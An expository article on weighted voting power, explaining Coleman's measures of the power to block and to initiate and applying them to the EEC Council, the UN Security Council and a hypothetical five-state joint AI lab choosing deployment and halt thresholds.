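# Power to block and power to initiate under weighted voting in a joint AI lab

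## Votes, thresholds and Coleman's three measures of power

Under weighted voting, some members of a body hold more votes than others. Shareholders in companies and member states of the International Monetary Fund vote this way. So could the members of a joint AI lab, which some researchers have proposed that several states own and run together. Suppose the lab's founding treaty gives members unequal votes, requires a large majority to deploy a model, and lets a much smaller group halt a training run. Which states could block a deployment or a halt, and which could bring one about?

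A member's weight is the number of votes it holds, and the threshold (usually called the "quota" in the voting literature) is the number of votes a motion needs to pass. A state with a fifth of the total weight can have far more or far less than a fifth of the influence. Luxembourg is the usual example of such a mismatch.

From 1958 to 1972 the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had six members. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A motion needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other five members cast exactly 11 yes votes, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes. Luxembourg had nearly 6 per cent of the votes but could never change the outcome. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, call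 such a member a "dummy".

The textbook story omits a second voting condition. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) explains that 12 votes were enough on their own only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Other matters that went to a weighted vote used the same weights but also required at least four of the six states to agree, so Luxembourg's vote could be decisive. France, Germany and Italy had 12 votes between them but were only three states, and a yes from Luxembourg would complete the majority.

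Weight can also understate power. *Voting Power* (Das and Rezek, 2018) reproduces an example from the American lawyer John Banzhaf in which five representatives hold 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes and a motion needs 5. The largest member can win with any one partner, while the other four can win without it only if they all combine. By Banzhaf's count, the largest member has seven times the power of the second-largest, with twice the votes. The second-largest member has exactly as much power as each member with one vote.

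### Counting swings

In all these examples, a member's influence depends on how often its vote changes the result, which can be counted. With n members, each voting yes or no, there are 2^n possible divisions. The yes voters in a division form a coalition, whether or not they agreed to vote together. A winning coalition is one whose combined votes pass the motion. A member has a swing in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member's votes.

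The American sociologist James Coleman turned these counts into three measures. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, separated the power to start an action from the power to prevent one, and a book chapter with the same title followed in 1971. Write w for the number of winning coalitions and s for the number of swings that a given member has. Then:

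- Power to act: A = w / 2^n. This is the share of all divisions in which the motion passes, and it belongs to the body as a whole.
- Power to block: P = s / w. Of the coalitions that would win, this is the share that the member could defeat by withdrawing. Coleman's own name for it was the power to prevent action.
- Power to initiate: I = s / (2^n − w). Of the coalitions that would lose, this is the share that the member could rescue by joining.

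The same s appears in both individual measures because swings come in pairs. Each winning coalition that fails without the member matches exactly one losing coalition, the same set minus that member, which succeeds once the member joins.

In a simple example, a lab has three members. North has 2 votes, East and West have 1 each, and a motion needs 3 of the 4 votes to pass.

| Yes voters | Votes | Result | Members with a swing |
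|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | Fails | |
| East | 1 | Fails | |
| West | 1 | Fails | |
| East, West | 2 | Fails | |
| North | 2 | Fails | |
| North, East | 3 | Passes | North, East |
| North, West | 3 | Passes | North, West |
| North, East, West | 4 | Passes | North |

Three of the eight divisions pass, so A = 3/8. North has a swing in all three winning coalitions, so its power to block is 3/3, or 1, meaning that nothing passes without it. East and West have one swing each, so each has a power to block of 1/3. The other five coalitions lose. North can make three of them win by joining (East alone, West alone, and the two together), so its power to initiate is 3/5. East and West can each do this only for North alone, so each has a power to initiate of 1/5.

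A member can block any decision when its weight is greater than the total weight minus the threshold, because the other members then cannot reach the threshold without it. North has this veto because 2 > 4 − 3. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, stresses that such a member is not necessarily a dictator. A dictator's weight must reach the threshold on its own, and North's is one vote short. P and I both equal 1 only for a dictator.

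For the 1958 Council, the same count over 64 divisions gives 14 winning coalitions under the 12-vote rule, so A is about 0.22. France had a power to block of 5/7 but a power to initiate of only 1/5. Belgium's figures were 3/7 and 3/25, and Luxembourg's were both zero. A state could therefore be fairly good at blocking Council decisions but rather poor at initiating them, and a single score for "power" would not show this difference.

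These measures count each possible division of the votes once, which treats every state as equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. Some critics dispute this assumption. The results describe what a rule makes possible before the members' preferences are known, and are not forecasts of how any state will vote. Coleman made the same reservation in 1968, when he offered the analysis as an input to predictions of behaviour rather than a basis for them.

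The formulas do not require a threshold above half the votes, but much of the literature imposes one, a practice Leech dismisses as "little more than a bad habit". One of Coleman's own examples was a fire alarm that any single member can raise. With three members, the alarm stays silent in only one of the eight possible divisions, when nobody pulls it, so A is 7/8. Each member's power to initiate is 1, but its power to block is only 1/7, since it can prevent an alarm only when it would have been the only one to raise it. Coleman also described farmers along a stream, any one of whom can decide to pollute it, while a decision to clean it up would probably need a majority. A rule that lets a small minority halt a training run also has a threshold below one half, so an analysis that admitted only thresholds above one half could not cover it.

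### The Penrose–Banzhaf index

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, counted swings before Coleman did. He published a measure of voting power in 1946, with the newly founded United Nations in mind. He reasoned that a powerful voter should be on the winning side more often than a weak one. How often a voter wins is a poor measure by itself, though, because it mixes influence with luck. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that Luxembourg was on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible divisions of the 1958 Council without affecting any of them. France was on the winning side in 42. Penrose therefore subtracted one half from the proportion of divisions a voter wins and, in a later version, doubled the result. The doubled measure is 0 for Luxembourg and 5/16 for France.

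The result can also be read more directly as the probability that a member's vote decides the outcome when every other member is equally likely to vote yes or no. Banzhaf arrived at much the same idea in 1965, during American legal disputes over equal representation, and the measure now carries both names. In *Voting Power Measurement*, a history of the field, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) conclude that Coleman was apparently unaware of Banzhaf's work, and that neither man knew of Penrose's.

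Coleman objected to the dominant measure of the time, the Shapley–Shubik index, because it came from a theory of games in which the winners share a prize. He argued that a collective body usually decides whether to take an action, and that the winning side cannot divide the consequences among its members as it would a prize. A decision to deploy an AI model seems to fit this description, since its effects would also reach the states that voted against it.

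The Penrose–Banzhaf index can be calculated from Coleman's measures. A motion passes with probability A, and P is the chance that the member could have defeated a motion that passed. A motion fails with probability 1 − A, and I is the chance that the member could have rescued a motion that failed. The index is therefore PA + I(1 − A). Both terms equal s / 2^n, so the index is also 2PA, 2I(1 − A) or s / 2^(n−1). It is the harmonic mean of P and I, meaning that its reciprocal is the average of theirs. For North, 2PA is 2 × 1 × 3/8 = 3/4, and the harmonic mean of 1 and 3/5 is also 3/4. East and West each have an index of 1/4.

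Coleman's measures can distinguish between rules that give members the same Penrose–Banzhaf index, although many writers took these identities as proof that he had merely restated Banzhaf. In the fire alarm example with three members, each member's index is 1/4. Under unanimity, only one of the eight divisions passes, but each member again has exactly one swing and an index of 1/4. Yet with the alarm, each member can start the action alone but can hardly ever prevent it (I = 1, P = 1/7), while under unanimity each can always prevent it but can hardly ever bring it about (P = 1, I = 1/7). This difference would matter greatly to a state choosing between the two rules for a dangerous training run.

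P and I have the same numerator, so they are equal exactly when their denominators are equal, which happens when half of all divisions pass and A = 1/2. For example, if three members have one vote each and the threshold is 2, four of the eight divisions pass, each member has two swings, and P and I are both 1/2. Raising the threshold to 3 increases P to 1 and reduces I to 1/7.

A simple majority gives A = 1/2 if no tie is possible. In the lab of North, East and West, the smallest possible majority is 3 of 4 votes, but A is only 3/8 because in two of the eight divisions the votes split two against two and the motion fails.

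Dividing the formula for I by the formula for P gives I / P = A / (1 − A). The right-hand side doesn't depend on the individual member, so under any given rule the ratio of the power to initiate to the power to block is the same for every member with any power at all. Since P cannot exceed 1, no member's power to initiate can exceed A / (1 − A). A member with a full veto has exactly this much power to initiate. If its veto comes from a threshold so high that the body can rarely act, A is low, and so is the member's power to initiate. *On the Coleman Indices of Voting Power* (Barua, Chakravarty and Roy, 2006) formally analyzes how the two measures relate.

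Applied work has often reserved the distinction for supermajorities. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018), for instance, uses Coleman's two individual measures only for the election of the Greek president, which required 60 per cent of the votes, arguing that the distinction matters only when the threshold is above 50 per cent. This is slightly too narrow, since the distinction matters whenever A differs from one half. It matters greatly for the fire alarm, whose threshold is far below 50 per cent.

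Analysts often normalise an index, rescaling it so that all members' scores add up to 100 per cent, but this removes the distinction between power to block and power to initiate. Every member's P has the same denominator, w, and every member's I has the same denominator, 2^n − w, so rescaling cancels both and leaves each member's share of all the swings. North, East and West then score 60, 20 and 20 per cent on both measures. Three equal members score a third each under simple majority, unanimity and the fire-alarm rule. Analysts still usually report the normalised version of Banzhaf's index, according to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025).

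A state's normalised score can fall even when its vote becomes more likely to decide the outcome. In an example adapted from Felsenthal and Machover, three states in a lab have one vote each, a fourth has none, and a motion needs 3 votes. The fourth state then receives a vote, and the threshold stays at 3. Each original member's score on the normalised index drops from 33 to 25 per cent, but the probability that its vote decides the outcome rises from 1/4 to 3/8. On Coleman's measures, each original member loses its veto, with P falling from 1 to 3/5, but nearly doubles its power to initiate, with I rising from 1/7 to 3/11. Whether a state benefits depends on whether it mainly wants to block motions or pass them, and the normalised index does not show this trade-off.

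### The Security Council

Coleman's best-known case was the United Nations Security Council, which has five permanent members with vetoes (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten rotating members without them. Under the Charter, a resolution on any matter of substance needs 9 of the 15 votes, including those of all five permanent members.

In *Voting Power in the UN Security Council*, Felsenthal and Machover (2014) count the ways a resolution can pass. It fails if any of the five permanent members votes no. If all five vote yes, it still needs at least four of the ten rotating members, and there are 848 ways to get them. So 848 of the 32,768 possible divisions pass. The rule is equivalent to a weighted one in which each permanent member has 7 votes, each rotating member has 1, and the threshold is 39. Four permanent members and all ten rotating members reach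 only 38, while five permanent members and any four rotating members reach 39.

Until an amendment took effect in 1965, the Council had eleven members and needed seven votes, again with five vetoes. *Squaring the circle* (Hosli, Moody and colleagues, 2011), a study of proposals to reform the Council, compares the power to act under the two rules. The individual figures in the table come from the same count.

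| | 1945–1965 | Since 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions that pass | 57 of 2,048 | 848 of 32,768 |
| Power to act (A) | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| Permanent member: power to block (P) | 1 | 1 |
| Permanent member: power to initiate (I) | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Rotating member: power to block (P) | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| Rotating member: power to initiate (I) | 0.0025 | 0.0026 |

A permanent member can block any resolution, but by joining it can turn fewer than three in every hundred losing coalitions into winning ones. Coleman found in 1968 that the original Council's structure left it "nearly immobilized" and that enlargement had further reduced its power to act. Felsenthal and Machover point out a computational error in the 1971 chapter's table of results, but the corrected figures support both findings. Enlargement reduced the power to act by only about 7 per cent. Most of the immobility comes from the vetoes.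 Five states all vote yes in only one of their 32 possible combinations of votes, so no rule with five vetoes can have a power to act above 1/32, or 0.031. Both versions of the Council come close to that limit.

If the vetoes were removed and the nine-vote threshold kept, 9,949 of the 32,768 divisions would pass, about 30 per cent. A permanent member's power to block would fall from 1 to 0.30, and its power to initiate would rise about fivefold, from 0.027 to 0.13. Its Penrose–Banzhaf index would rise from 0.05 to 0.18, so by that measure the five would be much more powerful without vetoes. But the great powers of 1945, as Hosli and colleagues recount, made clear that the Council could not exist unless they had vetoes. They wanted the power to block, so an index that averages it with the power to initiate would have been a poor guide to what they were bargaining for.

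The Council's practice also differs from the text of the Charter. Since 1946 an explicit abstention by a permanent member has not counted as a veto, and the Council later began treating absence and non-participation the same way. Felsenthal and Machover model this by giving each permanent member an equal chance of voting yes, voting no or abstaining, an assumption they admit is debatable. The power to act then rises to about 0.04. A permanent member can still block any resolution by voting no, but a rotating member's power to block roughly triples, from 0.099 to 0.30, because when some permanent members abstain, a resolution needs more rotating members to reach nine votes.

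## A five-member model lab: raising the threshold for deployment

A hypothetical lab has five member states, A to E, which hold 40, 25, 15, 11 and 9 of its 100 votes. These weights do not describe any real or proposed institution. The founders have agreed on the weights but still have to choose a threshold for the deployment vote, which decides whether to release or use a model. The options are 51 votes (a simple majority), 67 (roughly two thirds) and 80 (four fifths). These figures do not cover the separate halt vote needed to stop a model.

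Five members can divide in 32 ways. With a threshold of 67, eight of those divisions pass:

| Yes voters | Votes | Members with a swing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, E | 74 | A, B, E |
| A, C, D, E | 75 | A, C, D, E |
| A, B, D | 76 | A, B, D |
| A, B, C | 80 | A, B, C |
| A, B, D, E | 85 | A, B |
| A, B, C, E | 89 | A, B |
| A, B, C, D | 91 | A, B |
| All five | 100 | A |

The power to act at this threshold is therefore 8/32, or 0.25. B has a swing in six of the eight winning coalitions, so its power to block is 6/8. The other 24 coalitions lose, so B's power to initiate is 6/24. The power to act is 0.50 at a threshold of 51, where 16 coalitions win, and 0.156 at a threshold of 80, where five win.

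| Member | Votes | Power to block at 51 | at 67 | at 80 | Power to initiate at 51 | at 67 | at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.185 |
| B | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.185 |
| C | 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| D | 11 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| E | 9 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.037 |

### From a simple majority to two thirds

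With a threshold of 51, member A can pass a motion with B, C or D as its only partner. Those three together can also pass one without A, with exactly 51 votes. B has more than twice as many votes as D but no more power to pass or block a motion.

E is powerless because its nine votes would matter only if the other yes voters had between 42 and 50 votes, and no combination of A, B, C and D adds up to a number in that range. A and E together have 49 votes, two short of the threshold. Luxembourg was also powerless in 1958, but the cause was easier to spot there than it is from the weights 40, 25, 15, 11 and 9.

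Raising the threshold to 67 gives member A a veto, since the other four have only 60 votes between them, but reduces its power to initiate from 0.75 to 0.33. At 51 votes, A could turn 12 of the 16 losing coalitions into winning ones by joining them. At 67, it can do so for only eight of 24, because it now needs at least two partners. The higher threshold suits A if it mainly fears that its partners will deploy something reckless, but not if it expects to be the one asking for deployments.

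B does better, because its power to block triples from 0.25 to 0.75 while its power to initiate stays at 0.25. A and B together have 65 votes and need one more partner, but A without B needs all three other members.

The same two-vote gap explains why E gains power. Any third member can carry A and B past 67, and nine votes do this as well as 15, so C, D and E are interchangeable and have equal power. E's power to block rises from zero to 0.25, and its power to initiate rises from zero to 0.083. C and D keep the same power to block but lose two thirds of their power to initiate.

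### From two thirds to four fifths

If the threshold is 80 votes, B also has a veto, because the other four members have only 75 votes in total. A and B are now equal on both measures, even though A has 15 more votes.

Raising the threshold from 67 to 80 reduces the blocking power of D and E, although a small state might expect a higher threshold to increase it. A and B can no longer win with only D or only E, since they reach just 76 votes with D and 74 with E. The coalition of A, C, D and E, with 75 votes, also fails. D and E now have a swing only when both join A and B without C. Each therefore has one swing in five winning coalitions, down from two in eight.

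C gains from the same change. A, B and C have exactly 80 votes, so C alone can give A and B the required majority, while D and E can do so only together. C's power to block rises from 0.25 to 0.60. Its power to initiate also rises, from 0.083 to 0.111, even though the lab as a whole is less able to act.

Although D loses power, a higher threshold leaves fewer ways for a deployment to pass over its objections. Of the 16 divisions in which D votes no, deployment passes in six at a threshold of 51, three at 67 and two at 80. A state that wants fewer deployments is therefore better off at 80, but because of the vetoes held by A and B, not because of its own vote. If A and B both want to deploy, at 67 they need any one of the three smaller members, so D can stop them only if C and E also refuse. At 80 they need either C or both D and E, so D can stop them only if C also refuses.

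### Why power moves in steps

Changing the threshold or the weights affects a member's power only if it moves some coalition across the threshold. Coalitions in the lab can have 14 different vote totals from 51 to 100, so the 50 whole-number thresholds in that range produce only 14 different rules.

| Threshold | Winning coalitions | Power to act | E's power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 16 | 0.50 | 0 |
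| 52–55 | 14 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 56–60 | 13 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 61–64 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 65 | 10 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 66 | 9 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 67–74 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75 | 7 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 76 | 6 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 77–80 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 81–85 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 86–89 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 90–91 | 2 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 92–100 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |

The power to act falls steadily as the threshold rises, but E's power to block rises and falls. E is powerless at thresholds of 51, 65, 76, 90 and 91. At 92 it has a full veto, because the other four members have only 91 votes between them. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) describes the relation between threshold and power for fixed weights as "highly erratic", and the lab fits that description.

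Small changes in the weights can have the same effect. Suppose the threshold is 51 and D gives one of its votes to E, so that each has ten. A and D now have 50 votes together and need another partner, as do B, C and D. E's power to block rises from zero to 1/7, and D's falls from 1/4 to 1/7.

Members with unequal votes can have equal power because of the same arithmetic. At a threshold of 67 votes, C and E would differ in power only if the other yes voters could total between 52 and 57, enough for C's 15 votes to complete the majority but not for E's nine. A, B and D can total 51 or 65 but nothing in between, so C and E are tied. If the threshold is lowered by one, the critical range becomes 51 to 56, and A and D together have 51. C and D then each have a power to block of 1/3, while E has only 1/9. Any treaty that says "two thirds" should therefore say how to round, since a difference of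 one vote can change members' power.

Béal, Deschamps and colleagues (2021), in *Inconsistent weighting in weighted voting games*, prove a general version of this condition and show how common such ties are. With three or four members, all holding different numbers of votes, at least two have equal power at any threshold. For five members, they assume a very large total number of votes and treat every way of dividing it as equally likely. By their formulas, the chance that two members with different weights tie is at least 94 per cent at any threshold, and 100 per cent above two thirds. They acknowledge that real weights are not random draws, but such ties also occur in their real cases. The Union Technique de l'Electricité, a French association for electrical standards, gave its five groups of members 35, 27, 22, 8 and 8 per cent of the votes. Under its majority rule, the groups with 27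 and 22 per cent had equal power. A threshold of 75 per cent would have made the groups with 35 and 27 per cent equal, and a threshold of 80 per cent would have made the groups with 35, 27 and 22 per cent equal.

Members with very different weights can have equal power. In an example from *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008), three members hold 8, 7 and 2 votes and a motion needs 9. Any two of them can pass it, so all three have the same power.

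A five-member lab has few voting rules to choose from. Kurz (2011), in *On minimum sum representations for weighted voting games*, counts 117 different weighted rules for five voters, ignoring which voter is which. Boratyn and colleagues count 62 if the threshold must exceed half the votes. However finely the founders adjust the votes, they end up with one of these rules. With a threshold of 67, for instance, the lab's rule is the same as one with weights of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 6. Members' power can therefore take only a few values, so it can't follow their weights closely.

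The steps become much finer as a body grows. Kurz finds about 993 million rules for nine voters. In *Qualified Majority Voting*, Leech and Machover (2002) found weights that gave each of 27 states a chosen share of power, with an average error below 0.00002. A joint AI lab with a handful of members couldn't set shares of power that precisely.

Founders who want power to reflect votes can at least look for the threshold that brings the two closest together. *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* (Słomczyński and Życzkowski, 2006) studies this problem for the Council of the European Union. In the invented lab, a threshold of 66 gives the smallest sum of squared gaps between each member's share of the votes and its share of all the swings. At that threshold, the five members have 43, 24, 14, 14 and 5 per cent of the swings. A higher threshold is not always fairer. Machover argues that the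 71.57 per cent Sweden once proposed for the EU Council was too high to keep power closely proportional to weight.

A separate risk is that some members have no power. In bodies of three to five members with random weights, the chance that at least one member is powerless depends heavily on the threshold. *Dummy players and the quota in weighted voting games* (Barthélémy and Martin, 2020) extends the calculation to bodies of up to 15 members.

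### How the power to act falls

Raising the threshold may increase or reduce an individual member's power, but it can never increase the power to act, because with fixed weights it can turn winning coalitions into losing ones but not the reverse. Boratyn and colleagues note that when the threshold is above half the votes, the power to act is at most 1/2, since a coalition and its opponents cannot both win. They also note that if all n members have votes, it is at least 1/2^n, the value under unanimity. That minimum is 1/32 for five members and about one in 134 million for 27.

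How quickly the power to act falls between these limits depends mostly on how evenly the members share the votes. If every member is equally likely to vote yes or no, the yes side in the lab gets 50 votes on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far the yes total typically differs from that average, is half the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or about 26 votes for the lab. A threshold of 67 is less than one standard deviation above the average, and a quarter of all divisions reach it. With 27 equally weighted members, individual yes and no votes largely cancel out, so the standard deviation is less than 10 per cent of all votes and a two-thirds threshold is much harder to reach.

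Boratyn and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formula for the average power to act when every distribution of weights is equally likely. With the threshold q written as a fraction of the total, the average is approximately

1 − Φ(√(2(n + 1)) × (q − 1/2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. For five members the formula gives 0.49 at 51 per cent, 0.28 at 67 and 0.15 at 80. The lab's own figures are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.16, so its weights are fairly typical in this respect. The approximation comes from a theorem about large numbers of voters, and its guaranteed accuracy is poor, but in their simulations the actual errors were several orders of magnitude smaller than the guarantee allows.

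They also prove an upper limit for any particular set of weights. If the weights w are fractions of the total, the power to act cannot exceed

exp(−2(q − 1/2)² / Σw²).

This upper limit on the power to act is no help for a small lab. It is 0.80 at a threshold of 67 and 0.51 at 80, but the power to act cannot exceed 0.50 anyway. The limit becomes informative when many members share the votes, though it is still only a rough guide. For 27 equal members and a threshold of 75 per cent, the limit is about 0.034, while the true value is 0.003.

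Leech and Machover calculated how the power to act in a 27-member EU Council declines as the threshold rises, using every whole percentage from 51 to 99. It was 0.466 at 51 per cent, 0.075 at 67 and 0.015 at 80. The five-member lab has more than three times as much power to act as the Council at 67 per cent and ten times as much at 80.

Their calculation differs from the lab's in that they readjusted the weights at each threshold to keep every state's share of the total power constant. Up to about 75 per cent, every state's power to block rose and its power to initiate fell, without the reversals that occur for D and E. From 78 per cent the power to act stayed at about 0.0153, whereas with fixed weights it would have kept falling towards one in 134 million. By that point Germany had, within rounding, as many swings as there were winning coalitions, so it had a full veto. Keeping its share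 of power constant then required giving it more and more of the votes, up to nearly all of them. Leech and Machover leave the explanation of this pattern as an open problem.

Boratyn and colleagues drew 65,536 random sets of weights for bodies of three, six and nine members to study each member's share of power. At thresholds just above 50 per cent, the largest member's average share of power is considerably greater than its share of the votes, and it declines steadily as the threshold rises. The second-largest member loses most at low thresholds, then its share climbs to a single peak. Small members' shares of power stay near their shares of the votes up to higher thresholds. At unanimity, all members have equal power. The lab's two largest members follow this pattern. Across the three thresholds, A's share of the swings falls from 50 to 40 to 33 per cent, and B's rises from 17 to 30 to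 33.

Averages like these are useful to negotiators who must set a threshold before they know which states will join or how many votes each will hold. Once the weights are known, negotiators need a count for those weights, because no average would show E's position at 65, 66 and 67 votes.

### Computing the tables for larger bodies

For five members, pencil and paper are enough. The direct method, enumeration, checks every division in turn. Leech and Machover used it for 27 members, who can divide in about 134 million ways. Each further member doubles the work, so enumeration is impractical for a body of 190, which has more than 10^57 divisions. Generating functions count how many coalitions have each vote total without listing them. Each member with w votes contributes a factor (1 + x^w), and when the factors are multiplied together, the coefficient of x^k is the number of coalitions with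 exactly k votes. Adding the coefficients from the threshold upwards gives the number of winning coalitions. To find E's swings at a threshold of 51, one leaves out E's factor and adds the coefficients of x^42 to x^50. These are all zero, so E has no swings. The work grows roughly with the number of members times the total number of votes. Decision diagrams take the members one at a time and merge partial divisions that have the same possible outcomes from there on. At a threshold of 67, for example, all 16 divisions in which member A votes no are losing, so the diagram merges them. Decision diagrams also suit rules that combine several conditions, such as a share of the votes and a minimum number of states. No known method is fast for every set of weights. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra prove that even deciding in which of two bodies a member has more power is at least as hard as any problem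 in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The difficulty arises when there are many members with very large and irregular weights. International bodies usually have vote totals small enough for generating functions to give exact answers.

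## The same lab with a low threshold for halting

A joint lab also needs a way to halt a model in training or in use, and its treaty could let a small minority do so. A yes vote is then a vote to halt, and a member's power to initiate is its ability to make a halt pass that would otherwise fail.

Coleman's fire alarm is the extreme case. With five members instead of three, each member still has a power to initiate of 1, but its power to block falls from 1/7 to 1/31.

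The same arithmetic gives a worse result for his farmers along a stream. Any one of them can pollute the water alone, but if there are five, each has a power of only 3/8 to initiate a clean-up by majority vote. A very low threshold therefore suits an act the group fears will come too late, but is a poor choice for one it would rather avoid. Founders who think wrongly deploying a model would do more harm than wrongly halting one have a reason to make halting easy and deployment hard.

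### Why game theorists left out low thresholds

Much of the voting literature would exclude a halt rule of this kind. Leech traces the exclusion to game theory, in which two separate groups cannot both win a shared prize. Theorists carried this condition over to voting by requiring a threshold above half the votes. Kóczy (2006), in *Strategic power indices*, follows the convention and uses the usual term "proper" for a game in which a motion and its opposite cannot both pass. A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Voting Systems*, gives the practical reason: two winning coalitions with no member in common could pass contradictory motions.

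Coleman was modelling actions, so he did not need the restriction. Two separate groups can each trigger the same action without contradicting each other. In the lab, B might vote to halt the model for one reason and C and D for another, but the model stops either way.

A low threshold causes trouble when it also applies to the opposite action. If 25 votes could halt a training run and 25 votes could restart it, A and B could switch it off and on indefinitely. A low threshold is safer when passing the motion doesn't decide the matter. Under *Article XIV* of the draft AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It, one third of the member states can bring an amendment up for consideration, but a single state's rejection defeats it.

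A deployment vote and a halt vote can also conflict. With thresholds of 67 to deploy and 34 to halt, both cannot pass, because the two sides would need 101 votes and the lab has 100. If the halt threshold is 25, A, B and E can pass a deployment with 74 votes while C and D pass a halt with 26. The treaty then needs to say which vote prevails. Presumably it should be the halt, since otherwise any coalition with 67 votes could override it.

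Setting the thresholds too high creates the reverse problem, because both motions can fail. Suppose a deployment needs 80 votes and a halt needs 34. A, B and E have 74 votes, too few to deploy, and C and D have 26, too few to halt. The outcome then depends on what the treaty treats as the default. A model that is waiting for approval remains undeployed, while a training run that needs no further approval continues.

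### The halt vote as a mirror image of the deployment vote

Suppose the founders set the halt threshold at the smallest number of votes that can block a deployment. If the members have T votes in total and a deployment needs q, its opponents can block it with T − q + 1 votes, because its supporters then have at most q − 1. With 100 votes and a deployment threshold of 67, that number is 34. The halt rule is then the dual of the deployment rule, so a coalition can halt exactly when the remaining members could not deploy.

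The power to initiate a halt now equals the power to block a deployment, for every member. The proof takes four steps:

1. Pair each coalition with the members outside it. If the coalition has 34 votes or more, the others have at most 66 and cannot deploy. If it has 33 or fewer, the others have at least 67 and can.
2. Every winning coalition in the halt vote therefore matches a losing coalition in the deployment vote, and the reverse. In the lab, eight coalitions can deploy and 24 cannot, so 24 can halt and eight cannot.
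3. Take a group that cannot halt on its own but can once a certain member joins it. Before the member joins, everyone outside the group, including that member, can deploy. Afterwards the remaining outsiders cannot. So each swing in the halt vote is also a swing in the deployment vote, seen from the other side, and the number of swings, s, is the same in both.
4. The power to initiate a halt is s divided by the number of coalitions that cannot halt. That number equals the number of coalitions that can deploy, so the result is the power to block a deployment. In the same way, the power to block a halt equals the power to initiate a deployment.

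For example, C and D have 26 votes and cannot halt, but if B joins them, they have 51 and can. A, B and E have 74 votes and can deploy, but without B, A and E have only 49 and cannot. B's single change of sides therefore counts as one swing in the vote to halt and one in the vote to deploy.

The deployment figures for a threshold of 67 therefore apply to the halt vote, with the power to block and the power to initiate swapped. For instance, B's power to initiate a halt is 0.75, the same as its power to block a deployment. The power to act is 0.25 for deployments and 0.75 for halts. The fire alarm and unanimity are also duals, which is why their scores in the three-member example were the same two numbers, 1 and 1/7, in the opposite order.

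The Penrose–Banzhaf index is the same for both votes, as it was for the fire alarm and unanimity. The Shapley–Shubik index has the same symmetry, which Zick, Skopalik and Elkind call self-duality in *The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota*.

If no member changes its mind, a halt threshold of 34 adds nothing to a deployment threshold of 67, because every group that could halt a model could already have refused to deploy it. The halt vote is useful because it lets members vote again after they have seen more of the model. Suppose A, B and D approve a deployment and D then finds a fault in the model. D can join C and E to halt it, since the three hold 35 votes.

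### Lowering the halt threshold

When the threshold for halting is below 34, some members have more power in the halt vote than they had in the deployment vote. The table shows each member's power to cause a halt and to prevent one at four thresholds.

| Member | Votes | Power to initiate a halt at 34 | at 25 | at 15 | at 9 | Power to block a halt at 34 | at 25 | at 15 | at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
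| A | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| B | 25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| C | 15 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| D | 11 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| E | 9 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A member can halt alone once the threshold falls to its own weight, so larger members gain this power first. A can halt alone at a threshold of 34, B at 25, C at 15, D at 11 and E at 9. When the threshold is low enough for the smallest member to halt alone, every other member can too.

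C and D each have two swings whether the threshold is 34 or 25. Their scores rise from 0.25 to 0.33 at the lower threshold only because the number of coalitions that fail to halt drops from eight to six.

E loses its influence over halting when the threshold falls from 34 votes to 25. At 34, E can complete a halt only by joining B, for exactly 34 votes, or by joining C and D, for 35. At 25, B can halt alone, and so can C and D together, so neither needs E. E's nine votes could matter only if the other members in favour of a halt held between 16 and 24 votes, and no combination of A, B, C and D has a total in that range. C and E together have 24 votes, one short of the threshold.

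The phrase "a quarter of the votes" in a treaty has the same rounding problem as "two thirds". If it means at least a quarter, 25 votes are enough, so B can halt alone and E is powerless. If it means more than a quarter, the threshold is 26 and B needs a partner. B's power to initiate a halt is then 0.71, and E, one of its possible partners, has 0.14. With a threshold of 24, C and E can halt together, which raises E's power to 0.20.

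E is powerless again at thresholds of 10 and 11, because every other member can halt alone and E cannot. At 9, E can also halt alone, so its power to initiate rises from zero to 1.

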